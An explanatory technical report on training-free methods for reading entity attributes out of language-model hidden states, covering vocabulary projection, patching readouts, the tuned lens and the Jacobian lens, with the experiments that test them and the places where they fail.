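# Where training-free extraction of entity attributes from language models breaks down

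## What are training-free readouts of entity attributes, and when do they work?

Language models store facts about people, places and products in their parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and use those facts when they generate text. Researchers have looked for ways to see which facts a model associates with a name, such as a person's profession or a country's capital. Many of their methods train a classifier on labelled examples for each kind of fact. A training-free readout takes a vector that the model computed while processing the name and turns it into words using only the model's own components, so it needs no labelled examples.

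Two methods of this kind dominate the literature. Vocabulary projection, or the logit lens (2020), converts the vector directly into scores for words. The patching readout, or Patchscope (2024), inserts the vector into the model while it processes a second prompt, so that the model writes out an answer.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. "United States" becomes two tokens, and the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes four: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

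Each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between token positions, and its MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network) processes every position separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The *hidden state* $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ are what attention and the MLP add. A ten-token sentence in the largest GPT-2 has 480 hidden states, one for each token at each layer, and a readout starts from only one of them. In the models discussed here, attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at a token can contain information from earlier tokens but not from later ones.

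After the last layer, the model multiplies the state vector at the final position by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get one score per token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The model uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation.

Experiments on factual knowledge need facts in a uniform format, usually a triple of an entity, an attribute and a value, such as (United States, largest city, New York City). Many papers call these the subject, relation and object. Much of what a model has learned about the United States does not fit into triples, but triples let anyone check an answer by looking for the value in the text.

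### Projecting a state onto the vocabulary

In a normal run the unembedding matrix touches only the last layer's state. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried it on the earlier layers as well and described the result in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The calculation is short:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step. Each token's score is the dot product of the rescaled state with that token's row in the matrix. Roughly, the highest-scoring tokens are those whose rows point the same way as the state.

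A model's middle layers need not project to anything meaningful. nostalgebraist notes that a model could perform exactly GPT-2's computation but rotate the vector at every layer. It would lose no information, but its middle layers would project to gibberish. Real models seem to avoid this for two reasons. Layers add to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep one coordinate system in use throughout, and a standard training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it fits the early layers badly, since projections there are unreliable.

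One can run GPT-J (an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters and 28 layers) on a sentence that mentions the United States, and project the hidden state at "States" from, say, layer 22 onto the vocabulary. This ranks all of the roughly 50,000 tokens. To find the largest city, one checks the rank of "New", the first token of "New York". The calculation doesn't depend on which attribute is wanted, so the ranking would be the same for someone looking for the currency.

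*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) prints such rankings for several entities. For Chromecast, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J include "device", "Audio", "video", "Wireless", "HDMI", "USB" and "Google". Google is the maker, but only a reader who already knows that can pick it out of the list. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

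The same paper reports that when the model's attention fetched the correct value for a question, that value had an average rank of 999.5 in the projection of the entity's own state. A few very poor ranks can make an average much worse, so the typical rank may be better. Even so, someone who reads only the top fifty tokens will often miss a value that the model goes on to produce correctly.

Projection is also limited in principle, because it brings out information that bears on the next token, and a state can carry other information. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that translates "nourriture" as "food". The model may well have registered that the word is French, but the projection need not show this, because the next word is "food".

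### Why the last token of the name

Both methods usually take the state at the last token of the entity's name, partly because it is the only token in the name whose state can reflect the full name. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "United" contains nothing about "States", and the name could still be "United Kingdom" or "United Airlines".

Geva and colleagues showed that this state encodes many more of the entity's attributes. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 questions each, all of which the model answered correctly. For each entity, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs, removed common words and word fragments, and treated the remaining words as the entity's likely attributes. Then they projected hidden states onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top fifty tokens belonged to that set. At the last token of the name, the share rose through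 the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at the first token of the name, the token after the name, or the end of the question. For the vectors that enter the first layer, even the best single token of a name averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J.

So the model adds most of this material as it processes the name. Switching off the MLPs in GPT-2's early layers, ten consecutive layers at a time, lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. The model also uses what it has added. Blocking attention from the end of the question to the name, in the middle and upper layers, cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. These results suggest that early layers add associations to the last name token, information about the attribute travels to the end of the question, and attention there then extracts the matching value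 from the name token's state.

The 50% figure comes from a generous measure that counts any word appearing with the entity in Wikipedia. It is good evidence that the last token of the entity's name carries many associations, but weak evidence that any particular attribute value can be read from it.

GPT-2 and GPT-J are also old models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran related experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They again traced factual recall to early layers at the last name token, though they focused on that position from the start. In the Qwen-based models, however, early attention contributed more than the MLPs. A readout depends on where the associations end up and hardly at all on which component put them there, so the last name token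 still looks like the right place to read from in these newer families.

### Patching the state into another prompt

Projection yields associations with no question attached. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, supply the question. The researcher first runs the model on a source prompt and saves one hidden state. A second run then starts on a different text, the target prompt. At one position and one layer of that run, the saved state overwrites the state that the model has just computed. The run continues from there and the model generates text. In symbols,

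$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

where the right-hand side comes from the source and the starred indices mark the place in the target. Given a source state, five choices remain. For the largest city of the United States, the authors make them as follows:

1. The target prompt is "The largest city in x", with "x" as a placeholder for the entity.
2. The target position is the token "x", the last one in the prompt.
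3. The mapping $f$ leaves the state as it is. (A learned mapping becomes useful when the two runs use different models, whose vectors may differ in length or meaning.)
4. The target model is GPT-J again, although a larger relative of the source model could take its place.
5. The target layer varies. The authors try every one.

GPT-J processes a Wikipedia passage that contains "United States". The researcher copies the state at "States" from some layer, writes it over the state at "x" in some layer of the second run, and lets the model generate twenty tokens. The readout succeeds if they include "New York City". In their illustrated introduction to the method, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) do the same with Spain and look for "Madrid".

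Here the prompt specifies the attribute and the vector supplies the entity. Geva and colleagues found a similar division in ordinary recall, which probably explains why the method works. The layers above the patch can treat the inserted state like the last token of any other name and extract a value from it. Vocabulary projection is the special case where the researcher inserts the state at the very last layer, so only the unembedding step remains and the target prompt can have no influence.

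The extra layers are also the method's weak point. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the patch "can augment the representation with additional information". If the state at "States" carries the identity of the country and nothing about its cities, the later layers can still retrieve New York City, as they would for the written name. A success therefore shows that the remaining computation can get from the state to the value, but not that the value was in the vector. The procedure does exclude help from the rest of the source passage, because the second run has no access to it.

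### The GPT-J experiment

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the patching readout on facts that Hernandez and colleagues compiled in 2023, covering 25 factual and 8 commonsense attributes. For each fact, they drew five Wikipedia passages that mention the entity and cut each to at most 20 tokens.

The authors then kept a triple only if GPT-J generated the value within 20 tokens when given the target prompt with the entity's real name in place of "x". They also dropped attributes with fewer than 15 usable examples, which left 12 attributes and 1,453 datapoints.

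A readout counted as correct if the value appeared within 20 generated tokens for any target layer, which inflates the scores. The table gives the accuracy averaged over source layers, and the spread is the standard deviation across those layers.

| Attribute | Accuracy (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of a substance | 91.9 | 1.7 |
| Position an athlete plays | 72.2 | 7.2 |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 71.0 | 13.3 |
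| Country a food comes from | 63.8 | 11.3 |
| Company behind a product | 63.2 | 10.7 |
| Superclass of an object | 54.8 | 11.3 |
| Currency of a country | 51.0 | 8.9 |
| Task done with a tool | 48.1 | 13.2 |
| CEO of a company | 47.8 | 13.9 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 46.3 | 14.2 |
| Inside colour of a fruit | 38.0 | 18.7 |
| Constellation of a star | 18.4 | 5.1 |

The baseline was a probe, a logistic regression classifier trained to predict the value from the hidden state. The patching readout clearly beat the probe on six of the twelve attributes and clearly lost on one, the superclass of an object. The comparison favors patching more than it appears to, because six of the twelve attributes had fewer than 40 datapoints, which is very little to train a classifier on.

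A substance can only be solid, liquid or gas, so a model that generates twenty tokens at every target layer will produce the right answer fairly often by luck. Luck would also help explain why accuracy barely changes between the first source layer and the last, although the state itself changes a great deal. The score is compatible with two explanations. The name of the substance may be enough from the first layer on, or the target prompt may bring out the right phase with little help from the state.

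Constellations are at the other end of the range. The answer is a proper name from a long list, so a guess is seldom right. The filter keeps only stars that GPT-J places in the right constellation when the star's name is in the prompt. But when a single hidden state replaces the name, GPT-J fails to give the right answer in about four trials out of five.

The table omits the attribute "largest city of a country" because too few examples passed the filter. The paper's appendix reports 67.8% for it, which would put it in the upper half, but that figure comes from fewer than 15 examples.

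### Four possible outcomes

This kind of score combines cases that should lead to different conclusions. Suppose again that a researcher patches the hidden state at the token "States" into the prompt "The largest city in x".

The model may write "New York City" because of information in the state, which is a *correct readout*. It makes sense to include cases where the state contained only the country's identity and later layers retrieved the city. If the source and target models are the same, the answer still reflects the model's associations, even if the state itself didn't contain the city.

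If the model writes "Chicago" or unrelated text about rivers, but answers "New York" when given the written name, the method has failed to extract information that the model has. This is a *readout failure*. If the model could not name the city under any prompt, the same wrong output would indicate a *knowledge gap*, and a better choice of layer or prompt would not help.

The remaining case is *a right answer that did not come from the state*. New York often follows "The largest city in" in English text, so the model might write it almost regardless of what stands at "x". If the hidden state for another country also produces New York, then the original answer did not come from the state, but it still counts as correct in accuracy figures. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) describes a test for such cases on four newer models, the latest of them a Qwen3 model from 2025. The source prompt gives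 an object an unusual colour, the target prompt offers the usual colour and the unusual one, and only the unusual one counts as faithful to the state.

The filter in the GPT-J experiment is well designed to separate readout failures from knowledge gaps. The wording is the same with and without the patch, so a miss cannot be due to an unfamiliar question. But the filter is a narrow test of knowledge because it requires a correct answer in one particular wording. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports strong evidence that models encode facts in their parameters that they do not express in their outputs. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws a distinction that a single prompt cannot test. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like its training text, and *knows* it if it answers questions about it correctly across a range of equivalent contexts. The GPT-J filter excludes facts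 that the model would have given in another wording, so the accuracies in the table probably overstate how well the method works for facts that a model holds less firmly.

The filter does not protect against right answers that come from elsewhere. If anything, it makes them more common, because a value that the phrase "The largest city in" tends to bring out by itself is more likely to pass.

### The same attributes on newer models

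*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) retested six of the twelve attributes on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, two open models from 2024. It kept the generous rule about target layers and averaged over source layers 1 to 15. The patching readout reached 38% on Llama and 27% on Ministral. Constellations were weak again, at 28% and 15%. The score for a food's country of origin fell from 63.8% in GPT-J to 21% on Llama and 1% on Ministral, so an attribute that can be read fairly well in one model can be nearly unreadable in another.

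These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-J's, because some of the misses here must be knowledge gaps. When Li and colleagues gave each model the source text and the question in plain words, with no patched state, the models still found only 64% and 68% of the values. If a model can answer from plain text, it either has the value or can guess it, so knowledge gaps cannot explain why the patching readout scored 26 points lower than plain text on Llama and 41 points lower on Ministral. By this rough calculation, readout failures account for at least that many points of each model's misses.

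Li and colleagues argue that the baseline shows a flaw in the benchmark. The input text alone is enough to answer the questions, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a readout conveys anything about the model beyond that text.

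## Why is vocabulary projection unreliable in early layers?

Projecting GPT-J's layer 22 hidden state for "Chromecast" onto the vocabulary gives a list of tokens that a reader can at least recognise. In the first few layers of most models, the same calculation usually returns word fragments, punctuation or the last token of the name.

Vocabulary projection can fail in early layers for three reasons. The state may hold the right information, but in directions or at a scale that the unembedding matrix does not fit. It may mostly represent the token the model has just read, while the matrix scores tokens that could come next. Or the model may not yet have resolved which entity the name refers to, so the attributes are still in the parameters of later layers, not in the state. A better map from states to tokens fixes only the mismatch of directions and scales. If the entity is unresolved, the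 researcher has to read a later layer.

### A rotated state decodes to the wrong token

A toy model has vectors with two coordinates and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Paris" with the unembedding row (1, 0) and "Rome" with the row (0, 1). For a sentence about France, the final state is (3, 1). The dot products are 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", and softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 88%.

Now suppose that an early layer holds the same information turned anticlockwise by a quarter circle, and that later layers turn it back. The early state is then (−1, 3), and projecting it gives

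$$W_U h = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

"Rome" gets a probability of 98%. The early state still holds all the information, since rotating it a quarter turn clockwise recovers (3, 1) and "Paris", but "Rome" gets a higher probability here than "Paris" does at the end. (The example leaves out the rescaling step, which would not change the top answer.) A confident projection therefore does not show that the state fits the matrix.

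A constant shift causes a similar error. If the early state is (3, 5) and the later layers always subtract 4 from the second coordinate, projection again returns "Rome". Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The model's final scores come from the early state plus everything the later layers add to it, but vocabulary projection omits those additions. This causes little error only if the additions are small or average to zero.

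The unembedding matrix is built to read the last layer's coordinates, but earlier layers often don't use the same ones. Belrose and colleagues compared how the coordinates of hidden states vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023. Two coordinates with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Even without those two, the pattern changes steadily with depth, and in many models it changes sharply at the last layer.

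Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch as an angle in *Lexical Reference Frames*. For each state, they computed the direction in which a small change would most raise a token's final score, given what the remaining layers do in that context. In OLMo3-7B, an open model from 2025 with 32 layers, the direction that vocabulary projection uses for the token was on average 75 degrees from this direction after layer 16, and still at least 41 degrees from it four layers before the output. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so 75 degrees is closer than chance, and a direction at that angle still picks up some of the right signal. This would explain why projections from the middle layers are noisy but not random.

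No fixed correction can remove this gap entirely, because part of it varies with the context. Gu and colleagues calculate that a method using one direction per token and layer can reach an average cosine of at most 0.35 (about 70 degrees) halfway through OLMo3. For SmolLM3-3B the limit is 0.30. These figures come from a paper that promotes its own context-dependent method, and they are measured against the slope of the model's output around a single state, which Gu and colleagues call a reference rather than a ground truth.

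### Input tokens and favourite tokens

The computation starts from the embedding of the input token. In models that use one matrix for both input and output, a projection at the start compares the token's row with every row in the matrix, and the best match is usually the token itself. Gu and colleagues got the input token back at most positions in SmolLM3, which shares its matrix in this way, but almost never in OLMo3, which has two separate matrices.

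In some models, the input token remains the highest-scoring token for many more layers. Belrose and colleagues found that this was often the case in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, both from 2022. At the end of "United States", the projection then returns "States", which is a fair description of the hidden state but useless as an attribute. Names that contain the attribute's value are more misleading. Someone who looks for the country of the Bank of China and finds "China" at layer 1 will record a success, although the projection may only reflect the input word.

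Projection also favours certain tokens whatever the input. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over many positions, once from the projection of an intermediate layer and once from the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B (2021), the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits, so the projection gave the tokens that the model itself uses roughly 16 to 32 times less probability than the final layer did. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

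A token's high rank on an entity's list is therefore weak evidence by itself that the entity has that attribute. If "London" also ranks high for a Brazilian footballer and a brand of toothpaste, its high rank for a British novelist provides little information about the novelist. Projecting the states of a few dozen unrelated names at the same layer takes little compute and shows whether a token ranks high regardless of the entity.

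### How far can one trust the tuned lens?

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned correction in front of the projection:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation, and the vector $b_\ell$ can undo a constant shift. In the toy model, $A_\ell$ would be the quarter turn clockwise. Training the tuned lens adjusts both so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final-layer probabilities as closely as possible. This training uses ordinary text and does not fit a classifier to labelled facts, such as a list of countries and capitals. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than plain projection and predicted the text better.

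Even a corrected projection returns little useful information from the first layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to four models released between 2019 and 2024, the newest being Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these frequent first-layer tokens had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was rare (outside the thousand most frequent), the last layer replaced it nearly every time. Most attribute values are rare in this sense, so a name like "Madrid" at the top of a first-layer list deserves hardly any trust.

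If a state contains almost nothing about the next token, the tuned lens minimises its error by returning how often each token occurs in general, which it can do with $b_\ell$ alone. "The" at layer 1 therefore shows that a linear map finds little about the next token there, not that the model would write "the" if it stopped at that layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with a statistical guess and refines it, but the training objective would produce the same figures in a model that makes no guess.

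The evidence that the tuned lens tracks something real is better in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues took states from a run in which Pythia-6.9B judged whether a text was positive or negative, and patched them into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when the states came from early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from beyond a certain depth. That depth agreed well with the one at which the tuned lens showed the model settling on the permitted answers. The patching test does not depend on the lens, but it concerns the position where the model is about to answer, so the result may not apply to a name in the middle of a sentence.

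The tuned lens has a further drawback for extracting attributes because it is trained to reproduce the model's next-token distribution. After "Michael Jordan", the next token is likely to be a verb, a comma or "'s", so the lens learns to rank "basketball" low at the position where the model stores that attribute. Correcting the directions makes the lens better at predicting the next token, but not necessarily better at showing what the model associates with a name.

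### What remains after the correction

If mismatched directions were the only problem, a learned map should make projection reliable in the early layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran a relevant comparison on LLaMA2-13B, Vicuna-13B, GPT-J and Pythia-12B, all released between 2021 and 2023. They tried three ways to recover the token that the model would eventually rank first from a hidden state at the last position of a text. The first was plain projection. The second was a version of the tuned lens, fitted by linear regression from each layer's states to the final ones. The third was a patching readout with a target prompt that demonstrates repetition, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello", followed by a placeholder. This prompt encourages the model to repeat whatever token the patched state represents.

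This token-identity prompt beat both projections on all four models from layer 10 upwards, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Every method did badly in the first ten layers, where the token-identity prompt was no better than plain projection and the learned map was only slightly better than either.

Neither correcting the directions nor passing the state through the model's later computation recovers much in the early layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected this, because in these layers the model is still collecting information from the rest of the text. A state that has not yet received that context cannot determine the next token, however it is decoded.

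However, the experiment tests only the next token. Extracting an entity's attribute takes less context, often just the entity's name. In the same group's attribute experiment on GPT-J, patching readouts beat the trained probe most consistently when the source state came from an early layer. A state from layer 5 can predict the next word poorly and still identify a country well enough for later layers to find its currency. Identifying an entity still takes some layers when its name spans several tokens, and patching traces show its identity emerging step by step.

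### When no lens finds the answer

A researcher who projects every layer and never sees the right token can't necessarily conclude that the model doesn't have it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested a closely related inference with function vectors. A function vector is the average difference between a model's hidden states when the prompt contains worked examples of a task and when it contains none. Adding this vector to the hidden state for a new question can make the model do the task without examples.

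Nadaf used 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, a verb's past tense or a country's capital. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, all from 2024, which made 72 combinations of task and model. Nadaf counted steering as successful if it produced more than 10% correct answers, and projection as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was in the top ten for more than 10% of the questions.

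Nadaf had expected to find cases in which projection showed the answer but steering failed, and found only three. In ten cases, steering worked even though projection did not show the answer at any layer. Adding the vector worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32.

These ten cases show that a failed projection does not establish that a model lacks the answer. They are weaker evidence about what the projected states contained, because Nadaf took those states from runs without the function vector, and the answer may not have been retrieved until the vector was added. To test this, Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the answers from those states, with a control for networks that only learn which answers are common. The network succeeded in five of the ten cases, so in those the information was present in a form that projection cannot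 read. In the other five, every decoder failed, so the answer could be absent from the states or present in a form that none of the decoders captures.

Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 such gaps, and concluded that differences in how layers orient their states cannot explain the result. That conclusion is too strong, because the simplified lens could scale and shift each coordinate but could not mix coordinates, which undoing a rotation generally requires. A full tuned lens might have closed more gaps.

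The study also examines tasks rather than entities. A function vector for capitals carries something like the instruction to name a capital, and Nadaf reads the model at the end of the question rather than at the name. The 10 in 72 figure therefore doesn't estimate how often projection misses an attribute at a name's last token.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It replaces the layers above a state with an average of slopes. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, set out the construction, which has four steps:

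1. Run the model on ordinary text and pick a layer and a token position $t$.
2. For that position and each later one $t'$, compute how a tiny change in each coordinate of the state would change each coordinate of the final-layer state at $t'$. These slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over all pairs of positions and over many texts, which leaves one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer.
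4. To read a state, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and project the result onto the vocabulary as usual.

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, this is plain vocabulary projection. Like plain projection, it scores only single tokens, a limitation that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome.

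The J-lens is attractive for entities because it includes later positions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic invited, explains this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", several tokens before it needs the word. Plain projection treats the state at "Jordan" as a prediction of the next token, while the J-lens measures which words that state makes more likely from there on. According to the review, the original paper's tests support this account, since versions of the J-lens restricted to a single token position did only slightly better than plain projection.

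The J-lens counts as training-free under this report's definition because it fits no classifier to labelled examples. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that it also doesn't fit its map to a decoding objective. It does require computing an average over a sample of text, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) calls lens fitting, and the choice of text affects the result. The sample can be small. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, but the review cites their finding that ten work almost as well, and its own replication used 25 short ones.

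Gurnee and colleagues object to the tuned lens because it learns correlations. When a question requires an unspoken intermediate step, they argue, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the final answer. A state that encodes "basketball" usually occurs in texts where later layers compute related things, and the tuned lens, being a regression, learns to predict those too. A Jacobian measures only the effect of a small change to that state.

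The objection to the tuned lens still holds, because a regression picks up correlations between the current state and the states at other positions, while a Jacobian does not. A theorem in Yan and colleagues' paper seems to weaken this distinction. It shows that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of a least-squares regression of the later final states on the current one. But the proof treats the final states as a function of the current state alone, and in a running model they also depend on the states at other positions.

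### How far ahead, and how early, does the J-lens reach?

Yan and colleagues' more practical result is that the next few tokens and a few highly connected positions dominate the J-lens average, although it formally covers all later text. For every pair of positions in texts run through Qwen3-8B (2025), they measured the size of the Jacobian, which is how strongly a change at one position affects the final state at another. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or its immediate neighbours, and most of the others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or receive influence from many earlier ones.

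This could be a problem for attributes, since "basketball" may come ten words after "Jordan", but figures from Yan and colleagues suggest that the J-lens's longer reach helps with facts. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an unspoken intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. Averaged over six kinds of task, the ordinary J-lens scored 18.7, a version built only from each position's effect on itself scored 17.1, and a version built without those effects scored 15.0. On multi-step factual questions, the task closest to reading attributes, the two partial versions switched order. The version limited to each position's effect on itself scored 13.3, and the version without those effects scored 16.8, about the same as the full J-lens. These results are for one model, from a paper that describes itself as work in progress.

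The J-lens does not make the early layers readable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts its useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth, with noisy output before that. An early state has more layers to pass through before the output, and an average slope approximates many nonlinear steps poorly. Yan and colleagues found that this error shrinks in Qwen3-8B as the layer approaches the output. The toy model shows another way averaging can fail. If later layers turn the state clockwise in half of all contexts and anticlockwise in the other half, the two matrices cancel and the average is zero. Gu and colleagues found a milder, related problem in OLMo3, where the J-lens directions at mid-depth were 77 degrees off, no better than those of plain projection.

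*R-lens*, a 2026 post that modifies the J-lens, offers evidence that early layers do contain readable information. It leaves the model's forward computation unchanged but simplifies how the slopes pass back through normalization and MLP layers, so that errors accumulate less. At "Jordan", the modified lens returns "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens does so only at layer 20. At "Verona", the modified lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th.

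These examples show that a failed J-lens reading at an early layer can be a fault of the lens, but they don't quite show that "Italy" is already in the state at layer 5. Both lenses compress the later layers into a matrix, and if those layers tend to turn "Verona" into "Italy", some of that association can end up in the matrix. The state might then hold little more than the identity of the city. Removing the directions that the other lens finds for such intermediate concepts harmed the model's answers more than removing the J-lens directions did, but removing the direction for "Verona" would also harm an answer about Italy.

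Whether the J-lens works on small models is also disputed. An informal, unreviewed replication failed on the two smallest GPT-2 models, which have 124 and 355 million parameters. The J-lens gave the model's next token a worse rank than plain projection did at every layer tested in the smaller model and at all but one in the larger. The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and Belrose and colleagues note that plain projection already works reasonably well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, and that result is harder to discount.

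The invited review reports replicating several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model about 75 times larger than the bigger of the two GPT-2 models in that test, though it was not written as a reply to the test. Yan and colleagues also recovered intermediate concepts with Qwen3-8B. Size may well explain the disagreement. *R-lens* reports that its advantage over the J-lens was absent in the smallest models tested and grew with scale. But the GPT-2 models are also seven years old and differ from Qwen in many ways besides size. Until someone tests several sizes within one model family, a poor J-lens reading from a small model is weak evidence about what the model associates with a name.

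All these lenses apply one fixed matrix per layer. Gu and colleagues instead passed the state through the model's actual remaining layers, substituting a typical value for whatever attention would have brought in from other tokens. This uses no more context than a lens does. Averaged over all layers, its predictions stayed within one nat (about 1.4 bits) of the model's output in both OLMo3 and SmolLM3, while plain projection and the J-lens were several nats away until near the final layers. A single matrix therefore cannot reproduce much of the computation that turns an early state into a readable word. A patching readout can use that computation, but the result then depends on how many of the layers it passes through.

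## Why does a patching readout depend on which layers are used?

In a patching readout, the source layer determines how far the model has resolved which entity the name refers to. The target layer determines how many layers process the original placeholder before the patch replaces it, and how much computation is left afterward. A poor choice of either layer can make the readout describe the wrong entity, or even the placeholder itself, although the model stores plenty of information about the right entity.

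### From Wales to Diana in six layers

Ghandeharioun and colleagues traced names through the early layers using a target prompt that asks for a description instead of an attribute. The prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x", so the model describes whatever stands there. They took the state at the last token of a name and patched it into the same layer at the placeholder. The table summarises what Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer model from 2023, wrote for three names. The published traces for Diana and Will Smith stop once the model describes the right person.

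| Layer | "Diana, Princess of Wales" | "Will Smith" | "Paris Hilton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country in the United Kingdom | Smithsonian museum complex | A type of pasta |
| 2 | Country in the United Kingdom | A rock band | Hilton Hotels |
| 3 | Country in Europe | Actor and rapper | Hotel chain founded by Conrad Hilton |
| 4 | Title of queens | | Hotel company |
| 5 | Title of the Prince of Wales's wife | | Socialite and television personality |
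| 6 | Diana, with her dates | | Socialite and television personality |
| 7 | | | Placeholder for a variable or concept |
| 8–9 | | | Variable for any number of things |
| 10 | | | "x is a placeholder" |

The state at "Wales" first gives the country, then a royal title, and only at layer 6 the person. Hussein and colleagues noticed the same order in other names: the description first reflects the last token and then takes in the earlier ones, moving backwards through the name. (How the model joins these pieces depends partly on how the tokenizer has split the name.)

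Models resolve names differently across layers, and no single source layer suits every name. In Pythia 12B, the readout for "Smith" describes the gun maker Smith & Wesson at layer 1 and the actor Will Smith at layer 2. For "Alexander the Great", it describes Great Britain, then the Wall Street crash of 1929, presumably through an association with the Great Depression, and finally Alexander at layer 5. In Vicuna, the readout is correct for Will Smith by layer 3 but not for Diana until layer 6.

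These examples are hand-picked, but the averages show a similar rise. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the same procedure on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a question-answering dataset and measured how many words the output shared, in order, with Wikipedia's short description of each entity. In the Vicuna models, the overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the less popular entities.

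### Fluent descriptions of the wrong entity

After one layer, the state at "Smith" mostly represents the token "Smith", because only one layer has been able to add information from "Will". This isn't a problem in the source run, since later layers can still attend to "Will". The second run contains the patched state but not the word "Will", so the model has to continue from something close to a bare "Smith". Vicuna's output begins with "sonian", which completes the word "Smithsonian", and then describes the museum in the format of the prompt.

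The description's fluency comes from the target prompt and the layers above the patch, which together would produce an encyclopaedia-style description of almost anything, so it isn't evidence that the patched state identifies the right entity. The layer 1 state is compatible with many Smiths, and the second run describes just one of them, the museum. The trace therefore doesn't show that Vicuna first represents Will Smith as a museum and later corrects the error.

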